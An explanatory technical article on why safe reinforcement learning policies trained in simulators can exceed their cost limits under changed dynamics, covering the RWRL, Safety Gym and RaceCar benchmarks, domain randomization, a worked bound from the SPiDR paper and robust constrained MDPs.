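# Simulator-to-Reality Dynamics Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks: RWRL, Safety Gym and RaceCar

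## Constrained tasks, simulators and changed dynamics

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In safe RL, the agent must also keep harm, such as collisions or strain on a robot's joints, below a set limit. Agents typically learn in a simulator, and no simulator reproduces a real machine's motion exactly. A policy, the agent's learned rule for acting, can therefore stay within the limit throughout training but exceed it on a real robot. Researchers often study this failure entirely in simulation by training an agent on one version of a task, changing the physics, and measuring how much harm the agent then does. RWRL, Safety Gym and RaceCar are three benchmarks used for this purpose.

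### A cart, a pole and a stretch of track

RWRL (Real-World Reinforcement Learning) contains a task simple enough to illustrate the definitions. A cart slides along a track, and a pole hangs from a hinge on the cart. The agent must swing the pole up and hold it upright by pushing the cart back and forth.

The *state* $s$ is the information needed to predict what happens next, which here is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *action* $a$ is the push, a number between −1 and 1. After each action the system moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The rule $p$ is called the *dynamics*, and it depends on physical properties such as the pole's length, the friction in the hinge and the strength of the motor. The *reward* $r$ is a number given at each step, and it is high when the pole stands upright. A *policy* $\pi$ maps each state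 to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. The states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together make a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

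So far, nothing in the task stops the cart from running off the end. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which introduced RWRL, adds three limits to this task. The one relevant here keeps the cart's position $x$ between left and right bounds, $x_l < x < x_r$. The other two cap the cart's acceleration and the pole's angular velocity near the balance point.

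### Safety as a separate account

The usual way to write such a limit into the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds a *cost* $c$ to the MDP, a number charged at each step for unsafe behaviour. The cart pays 1 for every step outside its stretch of track and 0 otherwise. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, a paper on moving policies safely from simulators to robots, define the expected totals of reward and cost as

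$$J_p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad C_p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big],$$

and the agent's problem as

$$\max_{\pi} J_p(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_p(\pi) \le d.$$

The number $d$ is the *budget*, the largest expected cost a policy may incur. The subscript $p$ indicates that both totals depend on the dynamics as well as the policy, so the same policy can have different costs under different dynamics.

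A budget on expected cost is also weaker than it may sound. Without discounting, a policy that strays for five steps in every run meets a budget of five off-track steps per run, but so does one that stays on the track nine times out of ten and spends fifty steps off it in the tenth. With discounting, a violation late in a run counts for less than the same violation early on. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang et al., 2022) lists other ways to write the limit, including a cap on the average cost per step and a requirement that the total stay under the bound with at least a given probability. The latter would rule out the second policy if the required probability were above 90%.

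Instead of tracking cost separately, one could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the cart strays. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, object that a designer can specify how much harm is acceptable but has no formula for converting that into the right penalty before training. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, while one that is too severe may keep the agent from learning anything. A fixed penalty also doesn't limit harm during training, even if the final policy is safe. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. Unlike a penalty, a budget specifies that point.

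OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), uses a simpler example, a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In constrained RL, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried the fixed trade-off, which they call naive, on their own tasks. They used the reward $(1-\alpha)\,r_b + \alpha\, r_c$, where $r_b$ is the task's ordinary reward and $r_c$ is the number of constraints satisfied at that step. As $\alpha$ grew, the agents soon took the constraints into account, but too much weight on $r_c$ made them worse at the task.

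The adjustable fine may transfer poorly because the algorithm sets it from costs measured under the training dynamics. A fine just large enough to keep the cart on its track with the training pole may be too small with a longer pole.

Ray and colleagues address the criticism that someone still has to write the cost function in constrained RL, and may write it badly. This concern is fair but separate from dynamics shift, which can cause a policy to exceed its cost limit even when the cost function is written perfectly.

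### Why agents train in simulators, and what simulators get wrong

A simulated cart can leave the track repeatedly without anyone having to put it back. Simulation is also fast. Depending on the algorithm, As and colleagues ran between 5 million and 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. Real systems are slow, fragile or expensive to run, and usually only one is available.

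Some systems are too complex to simulate properly. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives data-centre cooling plants and the handling of soft objects as examples. Ray and colleagues expected such difficulties to push RL towards training directly in the real world, so they built Safety Gym to study how much harm agents do while they learn. Robotics still relies heavily on simulators, and researchers have since used Safety Gym to study transfer as well.

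Some simulator errors come from inaccurate parameter values. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes how hard it is to assign accurate values to friction, mass, inertia and aerodynamic effects, and errors in these values change how fast objects accelerate and what happens when they touch.

Other errors come from physics that the simulator leaves out. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that simulators often treat motors as perfect sources of torque. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, adds that simulated contact is mostly between rigid bodies with simplified surfaces. Some of this simplification is deliberate. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), many simulation pipelines save computation by using coarse time steps and cruder contact models, which produce motion that may look right but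 differs from a real robot's.

Delay does not fit the definitions above. If a motor takes $n$ steps to respond, the cart moves at time $t$ according to the push chosen at $t-n$. Position, velocity and the two pole variables are then no longer enough to predict the next state, because some pushes have been chosen but not yet applied. One remedy is to add recent history to the state. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite earlier work that did this for a robot vehicle with slow brakes. A policy trained without the delay does not receive this history, and may start to brake the cart too late.

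Machines also change as they age. Friction varies with wear and moisture, but most simulators treat it as constant. Often no sensor measures the wear on a joint or the build-up in a pipe, so the agent experiences the effects without observing their cause.

### What counts as a dynamics shift

A *dynamics shift* is a difference between the simulator's dynamics $\hat p$ and the true system's dynamics $p^\star$, with the reward and cost functions unchanged. When the true system is a physical machine, the shift is the *sim-to-real gap* in the narrow sense relevant here. Some authors use the term more broadly. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines the gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality, whatever the reason for the drop. Under that definition, two policies from the same simulator can have quite different gaps.

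Several other changes can make a policy fail without changing the dynamics. Safety Gym rearranges its obstacles at the start of every episode, which changes the starting situation but not how the robot moves in response to its motors. A camera error can give the policy the wrong pole angle even though the cart moves just as it did in training. *Physical AI* (2026) also distinguishes what it calls an objective gap, where success in the simulator is not success in reality. For example, a simulated robot gets credit for pushing a part in to the right depth, though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

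A real robot can meet all of these at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a bad result on hardware. To check the dynamics, *Physical AI* recommends replaying an identical sequence of commands in the simulator and on the machine and comparing the responses. Since the commands are fixed in advance, the policy and its observations do not affect the comparison.

Dynamics shifts differ in how closely the simulator could reproduce them. In a *parametric mismatch*, the simulator has the right equations of motion but a wrong value in them, such as a pole length shorter than the true one. Measuring the pole would be enough to correct it. In a *structural mismatch*, the equations themselves differ. RaceCar is the example among the three benchmarks because its training model has no term for the forces between tyre and ground, and adjusting its other parameters cannot supply them. A *time-varying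 mismatch* changes while the system is in use. RWRL can imitate one by letting a parameter drift from episode to episode until it reaches a limit and then resetting it, like a part that wears out and is replaced. A simulator fixed at the parameter's average value would still be wrong most of the time.

The line between parametric and structural mismatch is less clear in practice. As et al. hold some parameters fixed in training and vary them in the test, which they present as a way to mimic an imperfect simulator as well as an unknown value. This is partly justified, because to the agent a parameter that never changes might as well not exist. But training and test use the same equations, so the mismatch is still parametric in the sense above, and milder than a missing tyre.

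### A second simulator in place of reality

Trials on hardware are slow and can damage equipment, so researchers usually begin with a *sim-to-sim test*, in which they train an agent in one simulator and evaluate it in an altered one that stands in for the real world. Only the dynamics change, while the state and action spaces, reward, cost and budget stay fixed. The agent does not train in the altered simulator, so the test measures *zero-shot transfer*. In the cart task, As and colleagues train with the pole at its default length and test with it up to 0.25 units longer or shorter.

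Testing in an altered simulator can be informative even if that simulator is unrealistic. The altered simulator only has to differ from the training simulator in a way the agent could not observe, as a real robot would. Using a simulator also gives researchers advantages that no robot offers. They know exactly what they changed, so they can attribute any extra violations to the dynamics. They can repeat the run as often as they like, and they can train another agent directly in the altered simulator to measure how much reward was available there.

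The weak point of a sim-to-sim test is that a person chooses how the two simulators differ. Simulators built on the same physics engine share its treatment of contact and its numerical shortcuts, so a test between them cannot expose an error that both contain. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a rival benchmark suite, makes the related criticism that RWRL and similar suites simulate some of the challenges of real-world tasks in virtual environments but do not address real-world problems directly. Failing a sim-to-sim test shows that a policy is fragile, but passing shows only that it can cope with the changes the test's designers chose.

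### Training on many simulators at once

The plainest way to train is on the *nominal model*, the simulator with every parameter at its default value. *Domain randomization* replaces this single simulator with many. Let $\xi$ stand for a list of physical parameters, $\hat p_\xi$ for the simulator with those settings, and $\mu$ for a probability distribution over $\xi$ that expresses the designer's guess about the true values. As and colleagues write the constrained version as

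$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\, J_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\, C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi) \le d.$$

In practice, one draws a batch of parameter settings from $\mu$, runs the policy in all of them in parallel, and averages the results. This is easy to add to an existing training set-up, which partly explains why it has become the standard tool for moving policies from simulators to robots.

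Both the objective and the constraint are averages, which matters more for the constraint. Suppose the cart trains with a short, a medium and a long pole, all equally likely, and has a cost budget of 5. A policy with costs of 1, 3 and 11 averages 5 and satisfies the constraint, even though its cost with the long pole is more than twice the budget. Random draws also vary only the parameters in the simulator's equations, such as pole length, friction or motor strength, so they don't cover effects the programmers left out.

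### The three benchmarks

RWRL, which researchers at Google and DeepMind released in 2020, adds safety constraints and adjustable physical parameters to simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as the cart-pole and several walking bodies. It also simulates other problems that real machines have, such as delays and faulty sensors.

Safety Gym, released by OpenAI in 2019, puts a simulated robot in a cluttered space where it must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. The original environments vary the layout but not the physics. Later researchers added the dynamics shift used in transfer tests.

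RaceCar is a single task in which a small remote-controlled car must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. The agent trains on a simplified model of the car and is tested on a fuller one that includes tyre forces and motor dynamics.

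## Why a limit met in simulation can be broken on the true system

Training measures a policy's cost only in simulation, as $C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$, which is an average if there are several simulators. The *constraint underestimation*, $C_{p^\star}(\pi) - C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$, is the amount by which the true cost exceeds the simulated cost. The *slack*, $d - C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$, is the part of the budget $d$ that the policy leaves unused in simulation. A policy breaks its limit on the true system exactly when the underestimation is larger than the slack.

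If the cost limit is 5, a policy with a simulated cost of 3 stays within the limit on the true system as long as the simulation underestimates its cost by no more than 2. Training tends to produce policies with a simulated cost of 5, which break the limit if the simulation underestimates their cost at all. The underestimate can come from averaging over simulators, which hides the ones with high costs, or from an error that all the simulators share.

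### Training uses up the slack

Taking more risk usually earns more reward. For example, a car that passes closer to an obstacle reaches its goal sooner. The optimiser therefore moves to riskier policies until the simulated cost reaches the budget $d$, unless the policy with the highest reward has a simulated cost below $d$.

Neither of the algorithms that As and colleagues use rewards a policy for staying well below the cost limit $d$. CRPO estimates the policy's current cost before each update. If the estimate is above $d$, the update reduces cost. Otherwise, it increases reward and ignores cost. The other algorithm uses an adjustable penalty on cost, which falls whenever the policy's cost is below the limit.

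One could train with a stricter limit. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives the simulator its own limit $\tilde\ell$, which can differ from the real limit $d$. If a policy uses all of $\tilde\ell$, its true cost stays within $d$ as long as the simulator underestimates that cost by no more than $d - \tilde\ell$. With $d = 5$ and $\tilde\ell = 4$, the underestimation can be at most 1. Choosing $\tilde\ell$ is difficult because the underestimation is unknown.

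Optimisation can also make simulated results too favourable. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this *simulation optimisation bias* and defines it for algorithms that train on a finite sample of simulators. The optimiser fits the policy to those simulators, so the best average reward over the sample is, in expectation, at least as high as the best average reward over the whole distribution. The paper's formula covers reward, but the same problem can arise with a cost limit. A policy near the limit may meet it only because the sampled simulators gave unusually low costs.

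Drawing more simulators reduces this bias but does not help with errors present in every draw, which an optimiser can also exploit. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for learning from recorded data, warns that policy optimisation may exploit regions where the model is inaccurate.

### Averages hide the bad simulators

Domain randomization limits only the average cost across simulators, so a policy with a cost of 2 in one simulator and 8 in another meets a budget of 5 if the two are weighted equally. If the true system behaves like the second simulator, the average underestimates the policy's true cost by 3, and the policy exceeds the budget.

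Here the information needed to reject the policy was available during training. If the designer moved 90% of the weight to the simulator with the cost of 8, the average would rise to 7.4 and the policy would fail the constraint. Requiring the policy to meet the limit in each simulator separately would also reject it.

Averaging is less of a problem for reward than for a fixed cost budget. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, if the set of simulators is finite or sufficiently smooth, the policy from domain randomization loses only $o(H)$ reward compared with the best policy for the real environment, meaning that the loss grows more slowly than the length of the run, $H$. For example, a loss of $\sqrt{H}$ over 10,000 steps is 100 units of reward, or 1% of the total if each step can earn 1. But if a policy exceeded a cost budget of 25 by 100 units,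 its cost would be five times the limit.

### When every simulator errs in the same direction

In Example A.1, As and colleagues construct a small example that does not involve averaging. It has three states, at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The agent starts at 0 and chooses one of two actions, $a_1$ or $a_2$. Either action sends it to state 1 or state 2, where it stays forever. State 1 gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, while state 2 gives neither.

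The mismatch is a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/4. In every simulator, $a_1$ leads to state 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, and $a_2$ does so with probability $\tfrac12$. On the true system, both probabilities are higher by $\varepsilon$.

In this example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that lands in state 1 incurs a discounted cost of $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma) = 9$, so the expected cost of an action is 9 times the probability that it leads to state 1. As and colleagues set the budget to $9 \times 0.6 = 5.4$.

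| Action | Probability of state 1, simulated | Cost, simulated | Probability of state 1, true | Cost, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| $a_2$ | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Reward equals cost in this task, so $a_1$ earns more reward than $a_2$. Training selects $a_1$ because it also meets the limit exactly in simulation. On the true system, $a_1$ has a cost of 6.3, which exceeds the limit of 5.4 by 0.9. The safe choice was $a_2$, whose true cost is exactly 5.4. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because choosing $a_1$ with probability $q$ gives a true cost of $5.4 + 0.9q$, which is over the limit for any $q > 0$.

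The example holds for any budget from 5.4 up to just below 6.3, because a safe policy exists and training still picks $a_1$.

All the simulators in the example have the same dynamics, so $a_1$ has a cost of 5.4 in each of them. The average cost is therefore also 5.4 for any randomization weights that sum to 1. Changing the distribution $\mu$ doesn't change what the agent sees, so it doesn't change what the agent learns.

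The argument also holds when the simulators differ, as long as each one underestimates the policy's cost. Any weighted average of their costs is then also too low, so a policy whose average simulated cost equals the limit will exceed it on the true system. Checking each simulator separately was enough in the example with costs of 2 and 8, but it is not enough here, because even the highest simulated cost is below the true cost. Something like this could happen on a real car if none of the simulators models how its tyres slip.

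More accurate simulators reduce the violation but don't remove it. The underestimation in the example is $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or $9\varepsilon$, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 leaves an excess of 0.009, which most people would accept. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier rises from 9 to 99 because the same transition error affects a much longer future.

### From one wrong step to the total cost

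In the example, the simulators get a single transition wrong. In general there may be an error at every step, and As and colleagues' Lemma 4.1 bounds the combined effect. The derivation starts with an exact equation and replaces one term with an upper bound.

Fix a simulator $\hat p$ and a policy $\pi$, and let $V(s)$ be the policy's expected discounted cost on the true system from state $s$ onwards. Let $W_k$ be the expected discounted cost of a run that follows the simulator for its first $k$ transitions and the true system after that. Then $W_0$ is the true cost $C_{p^\star}(\pi)$. As $k$ grows, $W_k$ approaches the simulated cost $C_{\hat p}(\pi)$, because discounting makes the costs after step $k$ negligible.

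The runs behind $W_k$ and $W_{k+1}$ differ only in the transition out of $s_k$, the state at step $k$. One takes it from the true system and the other from the simulator, and both continue on the true system. Therefore

$$W_k - W_{k+1} = \gamma^{k+1}\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat p,\pi}\big[g(s_k,a_k)\big],$$

$$g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)}V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)}V(s').$$

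The quantity $g$ is the extra future cost due to one true transition in place of a simulated one. Adding up these differences over all $k$ cancels every intermediate $W_k$, which is why the result is known as the *telescoping lemma*:

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi) - C_{\hat p}(\pi) = \gamma \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat p,\pi}\big[g(s_k,a_k)\big].$$

As and colleagues write the sum as an average. Let $\nu_{\hat p}$ be the *normalised discounted occupancy*, the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with step $k$ weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. These weights sum to 1, so the right-hand side becomes

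$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu_{\hat p}}\big[g(s,a)\big].$$

We can't compute $g$ without knowing $V$, but we can bound it using the *Wasserstein distance* $D_W$ between the two dynamics. If each distribution over next states is a heap of sand, $D_W$ is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives its other common name, "Earth Mover's distance". At state 0 in the example, a tenth of the probability has to move from state 2 to state 1, a distance of 1, so $D_W = 0.1$.

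Moving probability a short way changes the expected future cost only slightly if nearby states have similar future costs. The *Lipschitz condition* makes this precise. It requires a constant $L_C$ such that

$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le L_C\,\|s-s'\|$$

for all pairs of states. In other words, $V$ is never steeper than $L_C$. A standard theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, then gives $|g(s,a)| \le L_C\, D_W(\hat p,p^\star)(s,a)$. Substituting this into the average and averaging over the simulators gives Lemma 4.1:

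$$C_{p^\star}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\Big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu_{\hat p_\xi}} D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^\star)(s,a)\Big].$$

The example provides a check. An agent in state 1 pays 1 at every step forever, so $V(1) = 1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, while $V(2) = 0$. These states are a distance of 1 apart and no other pair gives a steeper slope, so $L_C = 10$. The simulators are wrong only at state 0, which the agent occupies only at the first step, with a weight of $1-\gamma = 0.1$. The average mismatch is then $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, and the bound on the underestimation is

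$$\frac{0.9\times 10}{0.1}\times 0.01 = 0.9.$$

This is exactly the gap between 5.4 and 6.3. The bound is tight here because the probability shifts across the steepest part of $V$ in the direction that raises cost, but it will usually be looser. $D_W$ also has no sign. If the true probabilities were 0.1 lower than the simulated ones, the policy's cost would be lower in reality than in simulation, yet the bound would still allow an excess of 0.9.

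As and colleagues make a small slip in their printed assumptions by defining $L_C$ with the 1-norm, which sums the absolute differences between two states' coordinates, and $D_W$ with the straight-line distance. The two are the same in one dimension, but with $n$ coordinates the bound may need an extra factor of up to $\sqrt n$, which is 2 for the cart and pole. Using one norm throughout fixes this.

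### A penalty larger than the lemma requires

As and colleagues build their training method, SPiDR, on this bound. They add the mismatch to the cost at each step, so that the agent has to stay within budget with the mismatch included. Their Equation 4 sets the penalty at

$$\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\max_\xi D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^\star)(s,a).$$

This appears to be too large by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The total cost $C$ is a plain discounted sum, whereas the occupancy is normalised, so the two are related by

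$$C_{\hat p}(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu_{\hat p}}[c(s,a)].$$

For a single simulator, the right-hand side of Lemma 4.1 is then

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu_{\hat p}}\big[c(s,a) + \gamma L_C D_W(\hat p,p^\star)(s,a)\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is the cost to add at each step, so a penalty of $\gamma L_C D_W$ is enough. The paper also includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the penalty, but summing the discounted costs already applies that factor. Yu and colleagues use the unnormalised occupancy and get the smaller penalty for the equivalent problem with rewards. The conference poster by As and colleagues repeats the larger penalty.

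The error enlarges the penalty, which only makes the constraint stricter, so the proof that the resulting policy is safe still holds. But it can leave the agent with no feasible policy. In the example, the printed penalty at state 0 is $90 \times 0.1 = 9$ for either action. The penalised costs are then 14.4 for $a_1$ and 13.5 for $a_2$, both far above 5.4, so no policy is feasible. With the smaller penalty of 0.9, the penalised costs equal the true costs of 6.3 and 5.4, and training would correctly choose $a_2$.

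An inflated penalty matters more for the theory than for the experiments. The safety theorem assumes that the penalised problem has a solution, and inflating the penalty makes that assumption harder to satisfy. In the experiments, As and colleagues replace the penalty with an estimate and tune its multiplier, which absorbs any constant factor.

### Yes-or-no costs and the Lipschitz condition

Lemma 4.1 requires a finite $L_C$. The example satisfies this because its states are a unit apart, but in a task with continuous positions, a yes-or-no cost can make $L_C$ infinite.

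Suppose two carts have the same velocity, but one is just inside the edge of its permitted track and the other is just outside. Their futures are nearly identical, but the outside cart incurs an immediate cost of 1 and the inside cart incurs none, so their values differ by about 1. If the carts are 0.001 apart, $L_C$ must be at least about 1,000, and it grows without limit as they get closer, unless a difference in their future costs happens to cancel the immediate one.

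Many costs in the benchmarks jump in this way. Safety Gym's PointGoal2 task assigns a cost for touching a vase or entering a hazard zone. On the Go1, a four-legged robot that As and colleagues also used, the cost is 1 whenever a joint enters the outer quarter of its range. In RaceCar, the cost inside an obstacle is the car's kinetic energy, so gentle contact has a lower cost than a crash. This cost still jumps from zero at the obstacle's edge unless the car is stationary, and leaving the arena has a fixed cost of 1.

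Replacing the jump with a ramp that starts before the edge and reaches 1 at the edge could fix this. The ramp is never below the original cost, so a policy that keeps the ramp cost within a limit also keeps the original cost within it. However, the ramp makes the policy more cautious near the edge, and a steep ramp still makes $L_C$ large.

Even with a smooth cost, a limit met in simulation can be broken on the true system, because small differences between states can grow over time. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) shows that if one step of the system stretches the distance between two states by a factor of at most $K$, the optimal cost function has a Lipschitz constant of at most the cost's own constant divided by $1-\gamma K$. For a cost with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 10 when $K = 1$ and 100 when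 $K = 1.1$. The formula gives no bound once $K$ reaches $1/\gamma \approx 1.11$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it fails when states separate by slightly more than 1% per step.

The same threshold applies to a fixed policy. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) shows that when $K$ exceeds $1/\gamma$, a smooth reward guarantees only a weaker property called Hölder continuity. The difference in value is then at most a constant times the distance raised to the power $\ln(1/\gamma)/\ln K$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $K = 1.5$ that power is about 0.26, so making the distance ten thousand times smaller would reduce this bound only about elevenfold.

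Their most extreme case is the logistic map, which sends $x$ to $4x(1-x)$. Its reward is simply $x$, yet for any discount factor of at least one half, its value function has no slope anywhere and so cannot satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

It is less certain whether robot benchmarks behave like this. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) derives a similar exponent from the *maximal Lyapunov exponent*, the long-run rate at which nearby trajectories separate. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that this rate is typically positive in many continuous-control tasks, with examples in MuJoCo, the physics engine that As and colleagues use for their RWRL and Safety Gym tests. This gives some reason to doubt that $V$ is Lipschitz in those tests, but the guarantee lapses only if the rate exceeds $-\ln\gamma$ (about 0.01 for $\gamma =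 0.99$), and even then $V$ may not be rough. The result also covers only deterministic policies. Harder and Peitz show that adding a little Gaussian noise at each step makes the value function differentiable if the reward is differentiable. Such noise would smooth future costs on a real machine, but it would not remove the jump in a yes-or-no cost at the current state.

Another way to measure mismatch is *total variation*, the share of probability that has to move, regardless of how far. Yu and colleagues prefer it because it needs only bounded rewards, whereas they call the Lipschitz assumption "generally impossible to verify" in their setting. In Example A.1, total variation also gives a bound of 0.9.

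Total variation is of little use for simulators with almost no randomness. Asadi and colleagues point out that it equals 1 whenever two distributions have no outcomes in common, even if the outcomes are very close. If a simulator's position for the pole is slightly off at every step, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ and costs of at most 1, the bound on the underestimation is $9 \times 10 = 90$, even though the total cost can never exceed 10.

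### Two numbers nobody has before deployment

Even where the Lipschitz condition holds, a practitioner can't calculate the bound. As and colleagues acknowledge that $L_C$ and $D_W$ are unknown beforehand and that estimating them takes data from the real system. $L_C$ describes how the policy's cost varies across states of the true system, and anyone who knew that could calculate the true cost directly. Measuring $D_W$ is also awkward because the bound averages it over the states the policy visits in simulation. One would have to put the real robot into those states, including the dangerous ones, and compare its next movement with the simulator's.

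As and colleagues assume that the mismatch is finite, citing policies from similar simulators that have worked on several robots. The assumption is reasonable but weak, because if the state can only take values in a bounded region, $D_W$ can't exceed the width of that region, however bad the simulator is. Safety depends on how large the mismatch is, and successful transfers on other robots give little evidence of its size.

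Some real data makes the problem easier. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) represents each environment by a short list of numbers and estimates the real environment's list from $N_{\text{real}}$ samples. If $\epsilon(N_{\text{real}})$ is the expected distance between the estimate and the truth, the deployed policy's cost is at most $d + L_c\,\epsilon(N_{\text{real}})$, where $L_c$ is again a Lipschitz constant. The excess over $d$ vanishes if the estimate becomes accurate, but calculating how much excess a given error allows still requires $L_c$.

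Tangri and Calliess avoid both unknowns by starting from a policy that already runs safely on the true system. They record its runs and reweight them according to how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. This gives an upper limit on the new policy's true cost that holds with a chosen probability. The simulator's quality affects how much data the test needs, but not whether its guarantee holds. A team deploying its first controller on a new robot may not have a safe starting policy.

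## Training methods that allow for the gap, and what their proofs cover

Several training methods are designed to keep a policy's true cost within budget even when the simulator underestimates it. Some require the policy to meet the budget under the worst dynamics in a set. Others add cost where simulators' predictions differ, disturb the agent's actions during training, or let the policy adjust after deployment. Most come with some proof, but any proof of safety on the true system assumes something about that system that simulation alone can't confirm.

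### Meeting the budget under the worst dynamics

Domain randomization limits the average cost over many simulators. A *robust CMDP* limits the maximum instead. The designer chooses an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal U$, a collection of dynamics meant to include the true ones, and the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal U} J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal U} C_p(\pi)\le d.$$

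If the true dynamics $p^\star$ are in $\mathcal U$, the true cost can't exceed the maximum cost over $\mathcal U$, which is at most $d$. That is the whole safety proof. Choosing $\mathcal U$ and solving the problem are the hard parts.

Example A.1 from As and colleagues illustrates both. In the simulators, action $a_1$ leads to the costly state 1 with probability 0.6 and $a_2$ with probability 0.5. Both true probabilities are 0.1 higher. Reward and cost are each 9 times the probability, and the budget is 5.4. Suppose $\mathcal U$ allows each probability to be within 0.1 of its simulated value.

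| Action | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 4.5 (at probability 0.5) | 6.3 (at probability 0.7) |
| $a_2$ | 3.6 (at probability 0.4) | 5.4 (at probability 0.6) |

Only $a_2$ meets the budget, so robust training picks the safe action, which domain randomization could not do. This result depends on the size of the set. If the probabilities may be off by 0.05, the agent can choose each action half the time, because the worst-case cost of 5.4 is within the budget, but the true cost of 5.85 exceeds it. If they may be off by 0.15, even $a_2$ has a worst-case cost of 5.85, and no policy qualifies. Few real tasks are this sensitive to the set's size, but a set that is too small may miss the true system, and one that is too large may rule out useful policies.

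The table also shows that the worst dynamics for reward and for cost can differ. Reward is lowest when the agent rarely reaches state 1, while cost is highest when it often does, so the agent guards against two worst cases that can't occur together.

Many CMDP algorithms combine the two totals into one score, $J_p(\pi)-\eta\,(C_p(\pi)-d)$, where $\eta$ is an adjustable penalty weight. A natural robust version lets an *adversary*, a second optimiser working against the agent, choose the dynamics that minimise this score. But at any given $\eta$, the adversary must choose a single $p$ for both totals, so it can miss the worst-case cost. In Example A.1, reward equals cost, so the score is $(1-\eta)J_p(\pi)+\eta d$. While $\eta$ is below 1, the adversary chooses dynamics that rarely lead to state 1, which also make the policy's cost lowest. It switches to the dynamics that give a cost of 6.3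 only when $\eta$ exceeds 1.

### Ways to solve the robust problem

The first methods were designed to be practical. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) combined constrained and robust MDPs and proposed a "soft-constrained" solution, which penalizes a policy for exceeding its budget but does not rule it out. The algorithm improves the policy by gradient steps. A follow-up from the same group, *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021), also reshapes the reward to make training more stable.

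In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) considered how wear and uncalibrated sensors can reduce a policy's reward and also make it violate its constraints. They developed an algorithm to address both problems and tested it on RWRL tasks.

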